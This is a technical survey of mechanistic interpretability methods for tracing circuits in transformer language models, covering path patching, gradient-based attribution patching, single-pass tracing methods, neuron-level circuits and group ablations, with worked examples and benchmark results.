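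To test the whole circuit, the researchers mean-ablated every head outside it at every position. The margin fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the original. They called this closeness faithfulness. Faithfulness alone is a weak test, because a smaller version with about half the heads came within 0.1 of the original margin. They therefore also tested completeness, meaning that the circuit and the full model should still behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. The two behaved alike when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. However, a search for the worst case found sets for which the margins differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original, so the circuit must be missing something that the model can use.

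The explanation did predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more errors when Mary is repeated too. When the researchers added "Mary had a good day" between the clauses, the share of sentences in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. With a sentence about John instead, it was 0.4%.

### What later work changed

The diagram shows only attention heads. Wang and colleagues reported that removing all MLPs after the first destroys the behaviour, so some links between heads may run through MLPs. Franco and colleagues also found, in the single-prompt graphs described above, that head 9.9 finds the right name through different signals depending on the order of the names. A circuit averaged over many sentences merges those routes.

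Other studies report lower accuracy than the starting figure of 99%. Xu compared the same two logits on a different set of prompts and found that GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit in only 57% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Differences in prompts and scoring presumably explain part of this variation, but a gap between 57% and 99% on the same logit comparison means that the circuit's success may depend heavily on the sentences chosen.

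The classes of heads also differ in importance from one model to another. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns in three models of about a billion active parameters, mean-ablated each group, and counted how often the right name was still the top prediction:

| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Group whose ablation lowered accuracy most | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | Previous-token | −82 |
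| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | S-inhibition | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | Name mover | −18 |

Ablating the heads that looked like name movers in Pythia raised accuracy by 7 points, and ablating the previous-token heads in OLMoE raised it by 26 points. These differences don't prove that the three models use different circuits, because all three groups belong to the GPT-2 circuit and one model may have better substitutes for its name movers than another. In GPT-2 small, removing all three name movers lowered the margin by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Xu didn't use path patching, so the results show which groups each model depends on but not how the groups connect.

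### Path patching in a small model

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) traced a route from end to end in a transformer with the same stream width as Alex's. The model has an encoder, which reads the prompt, and a decoder, which attends to the encoder's output while writing the answer. Each has two layers of eight heads. A prompt assigns colours to symbols, say blue to B and pink to D, and defines a function by example: "B S D = pink blue pink". To apply S to another pair of symbols, the model must give the second symbol's colour, then the first's, then the second's again. The model reached 94% accuracy on 2,000 test prompts with new combinations of colours and functions.

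Direct attribution identified one decoder head as the main source of the answer. This head attends to the colour that should come next and copies it. To find which heads make it attend there, the researchers measured the accuracy of its attention instead of the final logits, so other heads that write the same answer did not affect the measurement.

Patching with averages can test paths in two opposite ways. The first design replaces what every head but one sends directly to the receiver with its average. The second replaces only what one head sends and keeps the rest. If three heads all supply the same information, removing one changes nothing, but keeping any one of them is enough, so only the first design finds them. If the receiver needs different information from each of two heads, keeping only one is not enough, but removing either does damage, so only the second design finds them.

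Tang and colleagues needed both methods, keeping one path at a time for the output head's keys and removing one path at a time for its queries. For the keys, the results pointed to encoder head 1.1. To find what fed that head, they patched a chain from an earlier head through the values of 1.1 to the keys of the output head, and averaged out all other direct paths to those keys. Encoder head 0.5 contributed most. It copies each symbol's position in the question to the same symbol in the definitions, and 1.1 passes that position on to the symbol's colour. For the queries, no single encoder head was enough, but removing one path at a time identified two heads that matter. One supplies the position of an argument in the function's definition and the other supplies the position of the function symbol. The researchers think that the model compares the two positions to work out which argument comes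 next.

To test the key side, the researchers swapped the positions of the two symbols in the values of head 0.5 while freezing the output head's queries. The output head's attention moved to the other colour, as predicted, and randomly shuffling the positions didn't have this effect. But accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, because two other decoder heads also write the answer. Removing any single head barely affected performance. The swap therefore shows that the traced path carries position information and influences the output, but that the model can often answer without it.

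A second model with three layers in each half and four heads per layer reached 96.0% on a harder version of the task. The researchers found the same roles in this model, but one head performed two of them. The first model's accuracy dropped to chance when they wrote the function symbol first, as in "S A B", which showed that its method is narrow.

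## How can all the paths in a model be scored at once?

Path patching tests one link at a time, and the analyst has to choose which one. That becomes impractical as the number of possible chains grows. Alex's reference model, which comes from a one-person, unreviewed project, has three layers, each with four heads and an MLP. Suppose we hold its attention patterns fixed. In each layer, a chain can pass through one of the four heads or skip them, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. The number of chains from embedding to output is therefore

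$$(5 \times 2)^3 = 1{,}000$$

If the attention patterns can also change, a chain can enter each head through its query, key or value, and the total rises to $(13 \times 2)^3 = 17{,}576$. Counting every position that a head can attend to in the eight-token stream raises the total to about 800,000.

There are far fewer links than chains. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report 32,491 links for GPT-2 small, a count that treats each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. Counted the same way, Alex's model has 262. Patching each link would take 262 forward passes per pair of inputs, which is feasible, but patching each neuron in a large model is not. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each would need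 its own forward pass.

Scores for individual links don't show which chains matter. A head may send a key tag to an MLP, and the MLP may send something unrelated to a later head. Both links are then strong, but no information travels along the whole chain.

### Replacing the intervention with a gradient

Attribution patching estimates the result of an activation patch without running it. It multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient of the margin:

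$$\text{estimate} = (c_{\text{source}} - c_{\text{base}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial c}\bigg|_{\text{base}}$$

One forward pass on each input gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. Edge attribution patching scores links in the same way. It still uses the change in the sender's output, but takes the gradient at the receiver's input, so the score leaves out whatever the sender passes to other components.

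Both methods assume that the margin changes in a straight line. The invented model from the discussion of path patching shows what happens when it doesn't. Two versions of a key tag each give V12 a lead of 2 over V04 in the upper heads' attention scores. With $\ell$ for the total lead, the margin is

$$m = 3 \tanh(\ell / 2)$$

At a lead of 4, V12 already gets 98% of the attention, so the softmax is saturated and the slope is only 0.11.

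| Change in the lead | True loss of margin | Loss predicted by the gradient | Average of five gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 2 (one tag lost) | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 4 to 0 (both tags lost) | 2.89 | 0.42 | 2.33 |
| 4 to −4 (query changed to K03) | 5.78 | 0.85 | 5.74 |

The plain gradient misses about 85% of the effect in the last two rows. The last column uses integrated gradients, so its average includes the steep part of the curve.

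Hanna and colleagues apply this idea to links in a method called EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings of the two inputs in five steps, run the model on each blend and average the gradients at every receiver. All the links share those five runs. Because blending the inputs changes every activation together, a link's score only approximates the effect of patching that link alone. Another version blends the activations layer by layer, which takes more computation in deeper models. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the circuits from EAP-IG matched the full model's behaviour at least as well as those from the plain gradient, though exact patching sometimes did better than both.

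Kramár and colleagues correct for the saturated softmax more directly. For queries and keys, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after that. In the example, this gives the right answer in every row because the margin is linear in the attention weights. Doing it for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

They also found that opposite effects can cancel in the estimate and hide a component. Suppose a component adds 2.0 to the margin directly and subtracts 1.6 through a later MLP. If the gradient overstates the second effect by a quarter, the estimate is zero instead of 0.4. To fix this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. They still treat the result as a first screening and verify the highest-scoring components with real patches.

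### Detecting bad estimates

It would help to know which estimates to distrust before running any patches. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the next term of the Taylor expansion for this. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin, the missing term is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, and one extra backward pass computes it. Its size relative to the first estimate is their reliability score:

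$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\text{estimate}|}$$

When both tags are lost in the example, the score is 1.9, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3 for flagging a component. Adding the missing term raises the predicted loss from 0.42 to 1.24, which is still less than half the true value. Applying the correction in several smaller steps brings the prediction closer to the true value.

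Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2, one correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and five reduced it to 3%. In Pythia-410M, one correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, but five lowered it to 18%. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, five corrections only reduced the error from 53% to 49%.

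Such errors can distort a circuit. In GPT-2, attribution patching understated the effect of head 4.11 by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while activation patching ranked it 7th. The reliability score flagged the head, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The score also raises many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were that far off.

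Most of the error came from the rest of the network, not the patched component. Correcting a neuron's estimate with the curvature of its own activation function pushed errors above 750%. This doesn't count against Kramár and colleagues' softmax repair, which Zhang and Wang left out of their comparison. A query or key feeds directly into a softmax, so the curvature that causes the error there is in the next step.

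### Relevance patching

Relevance patching keeps the formula of attribution patching but changes the backward pass. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, treat parts of each nonlinear step as constants:

- LayerNorm's standard deviation stays at its value in the base run.
- So do the attention weights.
- GELU multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the method freezes that factor.

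Some newer MLPs multiply two signals together, so the method halves the credit there to avoid counting it twice. With these parts frozen, the backward pass runs through a linear version of the network and takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of "Mary and John" prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956, probably because gradients through LayerNorm poorly approximate the effects of large changes, and freezing the divisor avoids those gradients. The correlation rose less for attention outputs.

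Freezing the attention weights would give the lower head in the key-value task's proposed route a score of zero, because that head affects the answer only by changing where the upper head attends. Yet the whole margin depends on it. Relevance patching also fails to correct the gradient's error for a neuron that is switched off in the base run. If a GELU neuron's input rises from −3 to 2, its output rises by 1.96, but the estimated change is −0.06 with the plain gradient and 0.01 with the frozen factor.

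### Tracing back from a single run

Every method so far needs a second input for comparison, and the result depends on which input is chosen. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) shows this with GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. An earlier study had used sentences with the year ending in "01" as the comparison. But almost any number is above 01, so the same heads are active for both sentences. The heads for comparing numbers stood out only when Ferrando and Voita used "00" instead.

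Their own method needs one forward pass and no comparison. It starts from the final residual vector and asks which of the vectors that were added together contributed most. If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, each part gets a score for how close it is to the sum,

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. Dividing by the total over all parts gives the importance of each link. The method discards links below a threshold and repeats the procedure from the vectors that remain. On a batch of 50 "Mary and John" prompts, this took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching.

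The method is fast, but its scores are unsigned because they measure proximity to the sum, not the effect on the correct token. It also follows only the values. In the key-value route, the lower head might still appear in the graph if its tag makes up a large enough part of the vector at position 3, but the graph wouldn't show that the upper head uses the tag as a key.

### One step of Unpack

Chen and colleagues designed their method, Unpack, to fill these two gaps. It also needs only one forward pass, but it starts from each component's positive or negative contribution to the correct logit or to a difference between two logits. Unpack then passes this credit backwards through queries, keys and values to the embeddings.

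The invented attention scores from earlier illustrate one step. The upper head at position 8 scores V12 at 6.0 and V04 at 2.5, so V12 gets 97% of its attention. If copying V12 with full attention would add 3 to the margin and copying V04 would subtract 1, the head contributes 2.88. Unpack first divides this among the attended positions by what each adds to the margin, which gives 2.91 to position 3 (V12) and −0.03 to position 6 (V04). It then splits the 2.91 equally between the key, query and value inputs, at 0.97 each. Each earlier component gets a share of the key and query credit in proportion to its term in the attention score, and a share of the value credit in proportion to its term in the copied content. The table assumes that the copied content comes only from V12's embedding.

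| Branch | Earlier component | Share of branch | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Lower head at position 3 (carrying K00) | 4.2 of 6.0 | 0.68 |
| Key | Embedding at position 3 (V12) | 1.8 of 6.0 | 0.29 |
| Query | Embedding at position 8 (K00) | 4.3 of 6.0 | 0.70 |
| Query | Lower head at position 8 (carrying R) | 1.7 of 6.0 | 0.28 |
| Value | Embedding at position 3 (V12) | All | 0.97 |

The next step starts from the lower head at position 3 with a credit of 0.68, part of which reaches K00 at position 2. Repeating the procedure produces a list of chains, each with a signed size and a label for every link. At an MLP, Unpack first divides the credit among neurons by how much their outputs help, then divides each neuron's credit among earlier components by their share of its input.

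Several of these steps are conventions. For example, nothing in the model requires the key, query and value to get a third of the credit each. The credit of 0.29 for V12 as a key is also doubtful, because that embedding contributes 1.8 to the score at position 3 and 1.7 at position 6, so it has almost no influence on which of the two positions the head prefers. Splitting the key credit by contribution to the difference between the two scores would give the lower head 97% of it instead of 70%.

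Another convention keeps credit from becoming very large when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a credit of 1 is divided between contributions of +1.0 and −0.9. Dividing by their sum, 0.1, would give shares of +10 and −9. Unpack never lets the denominator fall below 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, here 1.52, so the shares become +0.66 and −0.59. These add up to only 0.07, so most of the original credit is lost. With any floor from 0.2 upwards, the correct name ranked above both mentions of the other name on all ten prompts. But its average share of the credit rose from 22% at a floor of 0.2 to 42% at a floor of 2.0, so the rankings are more reliable than the amounts.

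### How well Unpack recovers a known circuit

Chen and colleagues tested six variants on 100 "Mary and John" prompts in GPT-2 small. Three follow only the keys, and the other three also follow the queries and values. "Neuron-weighted" is the MLP rule described above, and "norm" scores earlier components by the overall size of their effect on the MLP's neurons. "Aligned" uses the neuron-weighted rule but divides a head's credit among positions according to how closely each position's content matches what the attention block wrote.

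| Inputs followed | Rule | Correct name ranked first | Ranked first, ignoring the start marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | Neuron-weighted | 2% | 38% |
| Keys only | Norm | 1% | 55% |
| Keys only | Aligned | 21% | 58% |
| All three | Neuron-weighted | 64% | 99% |
| All three | Norm | 51% | 98% |
| All three | Aligned | 97% | 98% |

The headline figure of 97% applies to only one variant, but the choice of rule matters little once the start marker is excluded. Heads often attend to that marker when they have nothing to copy, and the first two rules give it credit for that attention. Following all three inputs matters much more than the choice of rule.

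A method that only detected copying would also rank the correct name first, so Chen and colleagues ran a more demanding test by tracing the margin in favour of the repeated name. The name's two mentions should have different effects, since the second triggers the suppression. With the aligned rule, the first mention received 22% of the positive credit and the second 7%. In control sentences without a repetition, a name in the second position received 24% when its own prediction was traced.

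The aligned variant, chosen on GPT-2, also worked on five Pythia models. It ranked the correct name first on 76% of prompts in the model with 160 million parameters, and on all prompts in the models with 410 million to 6.9 billion. The first mention always received more credit than the second, though the gap was narrower in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

The evidence for the links between heads is weaker than it looks. When Chen and colleagues started from a head in the GPT-2 circuit and looked for the class of heads known to feed it, that class was among the top 100 contributors in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better. But they looked only at the input (query, key or value) through which the link was already known to run. Without this filter, early heads and MLPs get large scores simply because many chains pass through them. On a task with no known circuit, an analyst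 wouldn't know which filter to apply.

They also checked the scores against interventions in all five Pythia models. They removed what a component sends to all later heads or all later MLPs and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Among components in the same layer, the average rank correlation between score and damage was 0.72 to 0.86 for links to heads and 0.86 to 0.96 for links to MLPs. This supports the single-step scores, but doesn't test whether the credit for a whole chain predicts the effect of cutting that chain.

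### Attribution graphs with readable units

A chain of heads and MLPs doesn't identify the information that passes along it. Anthropic's attribution graphs address this by replacing each MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce the MLP's output using a few active features at a time. The links between features can then have readable labels, such as "aunt" or "correct answer". The analyst has to train the transcoders for each model first, and the resulting graph describes the replacement model. If a transcoder reproduces an MLP's output badly, or reaches the same output in a different way, the graph can be wrong about the original model. To guard against this, analysts usually add an error term for what the features miss, but they can't interpret that term.

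The error terms can matter a lot. Jafari and colleagues studied Pythia-70M using sparse autoencoders, a related way of splitting activations into features, and found that removing the error terms for the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance.

Training a replacement may also be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced links between the model's own MLP neurons. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject, and small groups carried intermediate steps such as the state a city belongs to. Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia-70M's behaviour on a similar task, so the number depends heavily on the model and on how researchers define and select the neurons.

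### Agreement with interventions

The best common test is the benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which builds circuits of ten sizes from each method's scores. It replaces everything outside each circuit with activations from another input and measures how far the behaviour departs from the full model's. A distance of zero means a perfect match at every size. The last two columns give the distance on the "Mary and John" task, with a dash for methods that *MIB* doesn't include.

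| Method | Cost | Signed | Follows queries and keys | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | None | – | – | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact link patching | One forward pass per link | Yes | Yes | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | Two forward passes, one backward | Yes | Yes, poorly if saturated | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | About five times as much | Yes | Yes | 0.03 | 0.02 |
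| Relevance patching | Two forward passes, one backward | Yes | No | – | – |
| Information flow routes | One forward pass | No | No | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Unpack | One forward pass, then the recursion | Yes | Yes, in fixed shares | – | – |
| Transcoder graphs | Training, then tracing each prompt | Yes | No, in the original version | – | – |

EAP-IG did best on average, but on the harder science questions in Llama-3.1 8B the plain gradient had a slightly lower distance (0.18 against 0.22). Information flow routes did worse than random links in three of the eleven combinations of model and task.

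Exact patching performed surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues think this could be because they ran it on fewer examples to save time. Exact patching also tests each link with all the others intact, so its scores may not predict the effect of removing many links together.

Different methods can find different circuits even when each circuit has a low distance. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran EAP-IG and relevance patching on six tasks in five models, and found that the method influenced the circuit more than the task did. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%, mostly MLP blocks. Removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own.

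Attribution methods can agree much more closely at the top of a ranking. For a syntactic task in Pythia-1B, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that relevance patching and integrated gradients share 44 of their top 50 neurons. All 18 neurons that remained after the later causal tests were in the top 35 of both lists. Li and Subramani compared the top 10% of all neurons, where many scores are presumably small and the order is less stable.

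In Alex's model, an analyst could patch all 262 links exactly and keep the gradient methods for the 1,536 neurons.

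## How are MLP blocks and groups of neurons placed on a route?

The count of 262 links in Alex's model treats each MLP block as a single node. But each block contains 512 neurons, most of which may have nothing to do with a given answer. To place an MLP on a route, an analyst must find which neurons respond to the information the heads have fetched, and where those neurons' outputs matter.

### Splitting a block into neurons

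On the output side, the split works as it does for any other component. If neuron $n$ has activation $a_n$, its direct contribution to the answer margin is

$$a_n \cdot \frac{w \cdot (w^{\text{out}}_n - \bar{w}^{\text{out}}_n)}{\sigma}, \qquad a_n = \phi(w^{\text{in}}_n \cdot x)$$

with LayerNorm frozen. These contributions add up to the block's own, apart from any bias. On the input side, each earlier component $c$ adds $w^{\text{in}}_n \cdot c$ to the pre-activation, the number that goes into $\phi$.

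In an invented example, a ReLU neuron in the second MLP of the two-layer model receives 1.5 from the upper head, 0.4 from the first MLP, 0.3 from the embedding and −1.0 from the bias, for a pre-activation of 1.2. Each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the margin, so the neuron contributes 0.6. Removing the head's term makes the pre-activation −0.3, which switches the neuron off and removes all 0.6. Removing the first MLP's term instead reduces the neuron's contribution by only 0.2. A linear estimate of the head's effect would be 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, more than the neuron contributes in total.

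Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, linked heads to neurons using one of these input terms, the dot product of a head's output with a neuron's input weights. They started from "next-token neurons", whose output weights align with the embedding of one particular token. For each neuron, they took the 20 of 10,000 prompts that activated it most. They called a head active on a prompt if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average head's.

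In GPT-2 Large, one head was active in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as", for the neuron that predicts "as". The neuron for "number" had one head for rankings ("number one") and another for identification ("passport number"). The same neuron can therefore lie on different routes in different contexts.

The evidence for these links is modest. GPT-4 wrote a description of when each head is active, then used it to classify new prompts. The average score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Ablating a head lowered the token's probability more on prompts where the head was active, but the changes were small. Neo and colleagues suspect that similar or backup heads compensated. The threshold is also relative to the other heads, so it doesn't show whether a head's contribution is enough to switch the neuron on. Path patching, which Bhardia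 and colleagues used for their "Yes" and "No" neurons, measures that directly.

The input side is more complicated in many newer models because each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the stream. A head can affect the neuron through either sum, and the neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

### An MLP that does the last step

The modular-addition model of Exoo and colleagues has a route that ends in an MLP. The second head fetches the two numbers, and the MLP after it adds them. The vector entering this MLP points in almost the same direction as the sum of the head's OV outputs for the two numbers. For numbers $p$ and $q$, the neurons' pre-activations closely match

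$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{59}\,p + \alpha\right) + \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{59}\,q + \beta\right)$$

with one wave for each number. The MLP then combines these waves so that they reinforce each other at the right sum.

To check this, the researchers ran only the last part of the model, feeding the two OV outputs straight into the MLP without any attention. It gave the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs. The vector entering the MLP was also nearly the same whether the prompt gave a number directly or as a variable, so both kinds of problem use the same final steps.

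In the key-value task, the model only has to copy V12, without any such calculation, so it is harder to predict what an MLP would do. The MLP could build the key tags that a later head matches, or strengthen a value that a head has already copied.

### Why the first MLP is a poor clue

Ablating the first MLP can ruin almost any behaviour. The result from *Copy Suppression* suggests that GPT-2 small's later layers get each token's identity from this block's output, so removing the block would be much like removing the embeddings. Later heads would lose the information they need for their queries, keys and values at every position. The margin would collapse whichever route the model used, so the collapse isn't evidence for one route over another.

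Some models don't need the block at all. Exoo and colleagues left out the first-layer MLP because they found it unnecessary for their task.

To localise the block's role, the analyst can use a narrower intervention, for example changing only what the first MLP sends to the upper head's keys, and see whether the head still prefers V12. Ablating the first MLP only at the prediction position would miss its contributions at earlier tokens. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contributes to the next token. In the first layer, the neuron with the largest contribution was at an earlier token more than half of the time.

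*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studies how a small model closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses two neurons in the first MLP. One responds to either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as a key, to find the opening mark, and the second neuron's output as a value, to copy its type. Ablating the whole MLP would have removed both signals without showing that the head uses them differently.

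### How few neurons does a behaviour need?

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues tested neuron circuits on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The task comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) and has four sentence templates, from "The parents", which needs "are", to sentences with a second noun between the subject and the verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, Arora's team ranked the neurons on 300 sentence pairs and tested the resulting circuit on 40 others. The margin was the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one.

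They scored a circuit $C$ by

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the margin with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated and $m(\varnothing)$ is the margin with everything ablated. Their completeness score uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, since nothing outside it should be able to do the task. This is a different test from the one Wang and colleagues called completeness.

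About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both. A neuron at two token positions counts as two, so the group is a small part of a model with more than 450,000 neurons at every position.

Earlier studies found neurons a poor basis for circuits and preferred sparse autoencoders, partly because they measured the entries of the MLP's output vector. A single neuron generally writes to all of those entries. Measuring the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits when Arora and colleagues ranked units by integrated gradients, but with relevance patching the neuron circuits were about as small. The test also gave the autoencoders an advantage by allowing their uninterpretable error terms into the circuit. In tests on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, activations again did better than outputs,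 and neurons came close to autoencoder features.

The circuits are much less sparse in links than in neurons, so a short list of neurons can be connected by a very large number of routes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 links between those neurons to get above 80% faithfulness.

Such a list also leaves out the attention heads. In "The secretaries near the cars", the most important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. Those at "cars", where the model predicts the verb, are mostly in the last few layers and respond to the form of the verb. Only attention can carry information from one position to the other, so at least one head must connect the two sets.

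For the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of them by hand and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. The six groups match those Anthropic had found in a different model using transcoders, but the match is less striking because the researchers knew the earlier result and chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons.

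For most of the 50 questions of this kind, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal activation could make the model name the state instead of the capital.

### Forming groups

Neurons with such a large individual effect may be the exception. If eight neurons each add 0.4 to a margin of 2.9, removing any one of them leaves a margin of 2.5 and the answer stays the same, but removing all eight leaves −0.3 and the answer becomes wrong. A saturated softmax can mask the effect of a single neuron even more, as in the earlier example where losing one of two key tags caused little loss but losing both caused a total loss.

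The reverse also happens. If one neuron adds 2 to the margin and another subtracts 2, removing either changes the margin but removing both does not. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* counts both parts of such a pair as important, because a test that only removed them together would find neither. The result of a group ablation therefore depends on how the analyst forms the group:

| Rule for grouping | What the neurons share | Risk |
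|---|---|---|
| Highest attribution | A large effect on the answer | Opposite effects cancel when the group is ablated |
| Same sign of effect | All raise the margin, or all lower it | They may respond to unrelated inputs |
| Same gradient direction | Training changed them in ways that moved a score the same way | Their present effect may be different |
| Same feature | All feed one direction in the stream | The feature may not matter for the answer |

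*ADAG* automates the sorting that the researchers did by hand for Dallas. It describes each neuron by two lists of numbers: how much each input token contributes to its activation, and how much it contributes to each likely output token. Two neurons are similar if both lists match. The method sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\,s_{\text{in}}\,s_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}}$$

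If two neurons respond to the same tokens ($s_{\text{in}} = 0.9$) but have nearly unrelated effects ($s_{\text{out}} = 0.1$), the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. If their effects are opposite, the harmonic mean is zero.

With 16 groups on the state-capital questions, Arora and colleagues found that only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method. But the groups were barely distinct, with a silhouette score of 0.07 on a measure where well-separated groups score 1 and overlapping ones score about 0. The researchers also choose the number of groups, so the boundaries are partly a matter of convention.

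### A group ablation on the key-value task

In his unreviewed draft of April 2026, Alex tested neuron groups in his key-value model. He first fitted 64 learned features to the residual stream after the third layer. Two pairs of these features, "family 7" and "family 4", grew as the model learned to answer, and he tracked a score for each pair.

He then labelled neurons by how training had moved these scores between steps 1,750 and 2,500. If $\theta_n$ stands for the input weights, bias and output weights of neuron $n$, and $s$ for a score, the change due to that neuron is approximately

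$$\Delta s_n \approx \nabla_{\theta_n} s \cdot \Delta\theta_n$$

Across the first and third MLPs, 484 neurons had updates that raised both scores ("shared positive"), 316 had updates that lowered both ("shared negative") and 224 had updates that raised one and lowered the other ("conflict"). At step 2,500, Alex set the activations of the top eight neurons in each group to zero.

| Group ablated | Family 4 score | Family 7 score | Answer accuracy |
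|---|---|---|---|
| Shared positive | −5.8% | −3.2% | +0.4 points |
| Shared negative | −19.2% | −20.8% | +0.7 points |
| Conflict | +1.6% | −0.3% | Not given |

The neurons whose updates had been lowering the scores turned out to support them most. This is possible because the labels show only the direction in which training changed a neuron's contribution, while ablation measures how large that contribution is. A neuron whose contribution falls from 5 to 4 gets a negative label but still contributes far more than one whose contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.3. An analyst who used the labels to find the neurons that matter at step 2,500 would have chosen the wrong group.

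The eight neurons in the shared positive group also had the same label, but some had opposite effects at the time of the test, and such effects can partly cancel when neurons are ablated together. Ablating L0N326 alone lowered the two scores by an average of 0.013, more than the 0.009 from ablating all eight. Ablating another member, L0N302, raised the scores by 0.020.

The accuracy column is also evidence that a neuron group can support a feature without being necessary for the behaviour. Accuracy before the ablation was 36.5%. The reported fractions are consistent with 247 correct answers out of 677 before the shared negative group was removed and 252 after. A gain of five answers is too small to show that these neurons were harmful, but there is no sign that the model needed them.

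Alex attributes this to compensation and overlap between neurons. The features may also matter less than their growth suggested. They are active more than half the time on average, and he warns that a feature number is a coordinate for tracking rather than a natural part of the mechanism. Accuracy changes only when a different token ranks first, so the answer margin might have fallen on many reads without affecting it. The test also didn't include random groups of eight for comparison, so it is unclear how unusual a 20% drop in a feature score is.

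### Units other than ordinary neurons

One remedy for this much overlap between neurons is to train a model in which they can't overlap. Gao and colleagues did this by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They trained the models on Python code and, for each of 20 simple tasks, searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else mean-ablated. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 links.

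Another of their circuits closely resembles the two-step solution proposed for the key-value task. After a variable name, the model must predict ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defined it as a set, and a later head uses that name as a key to fetch the type.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict that one model would fail on long lists. The model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, so a longer list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail as predicted.

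The drawback is that the method explains only a model trained for the purpose. Such models are very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers don't expect them to be as capable as the best ordinary ones. Alex's model is small enough to retrain this way, but the retrained model might solve the task by a different route.

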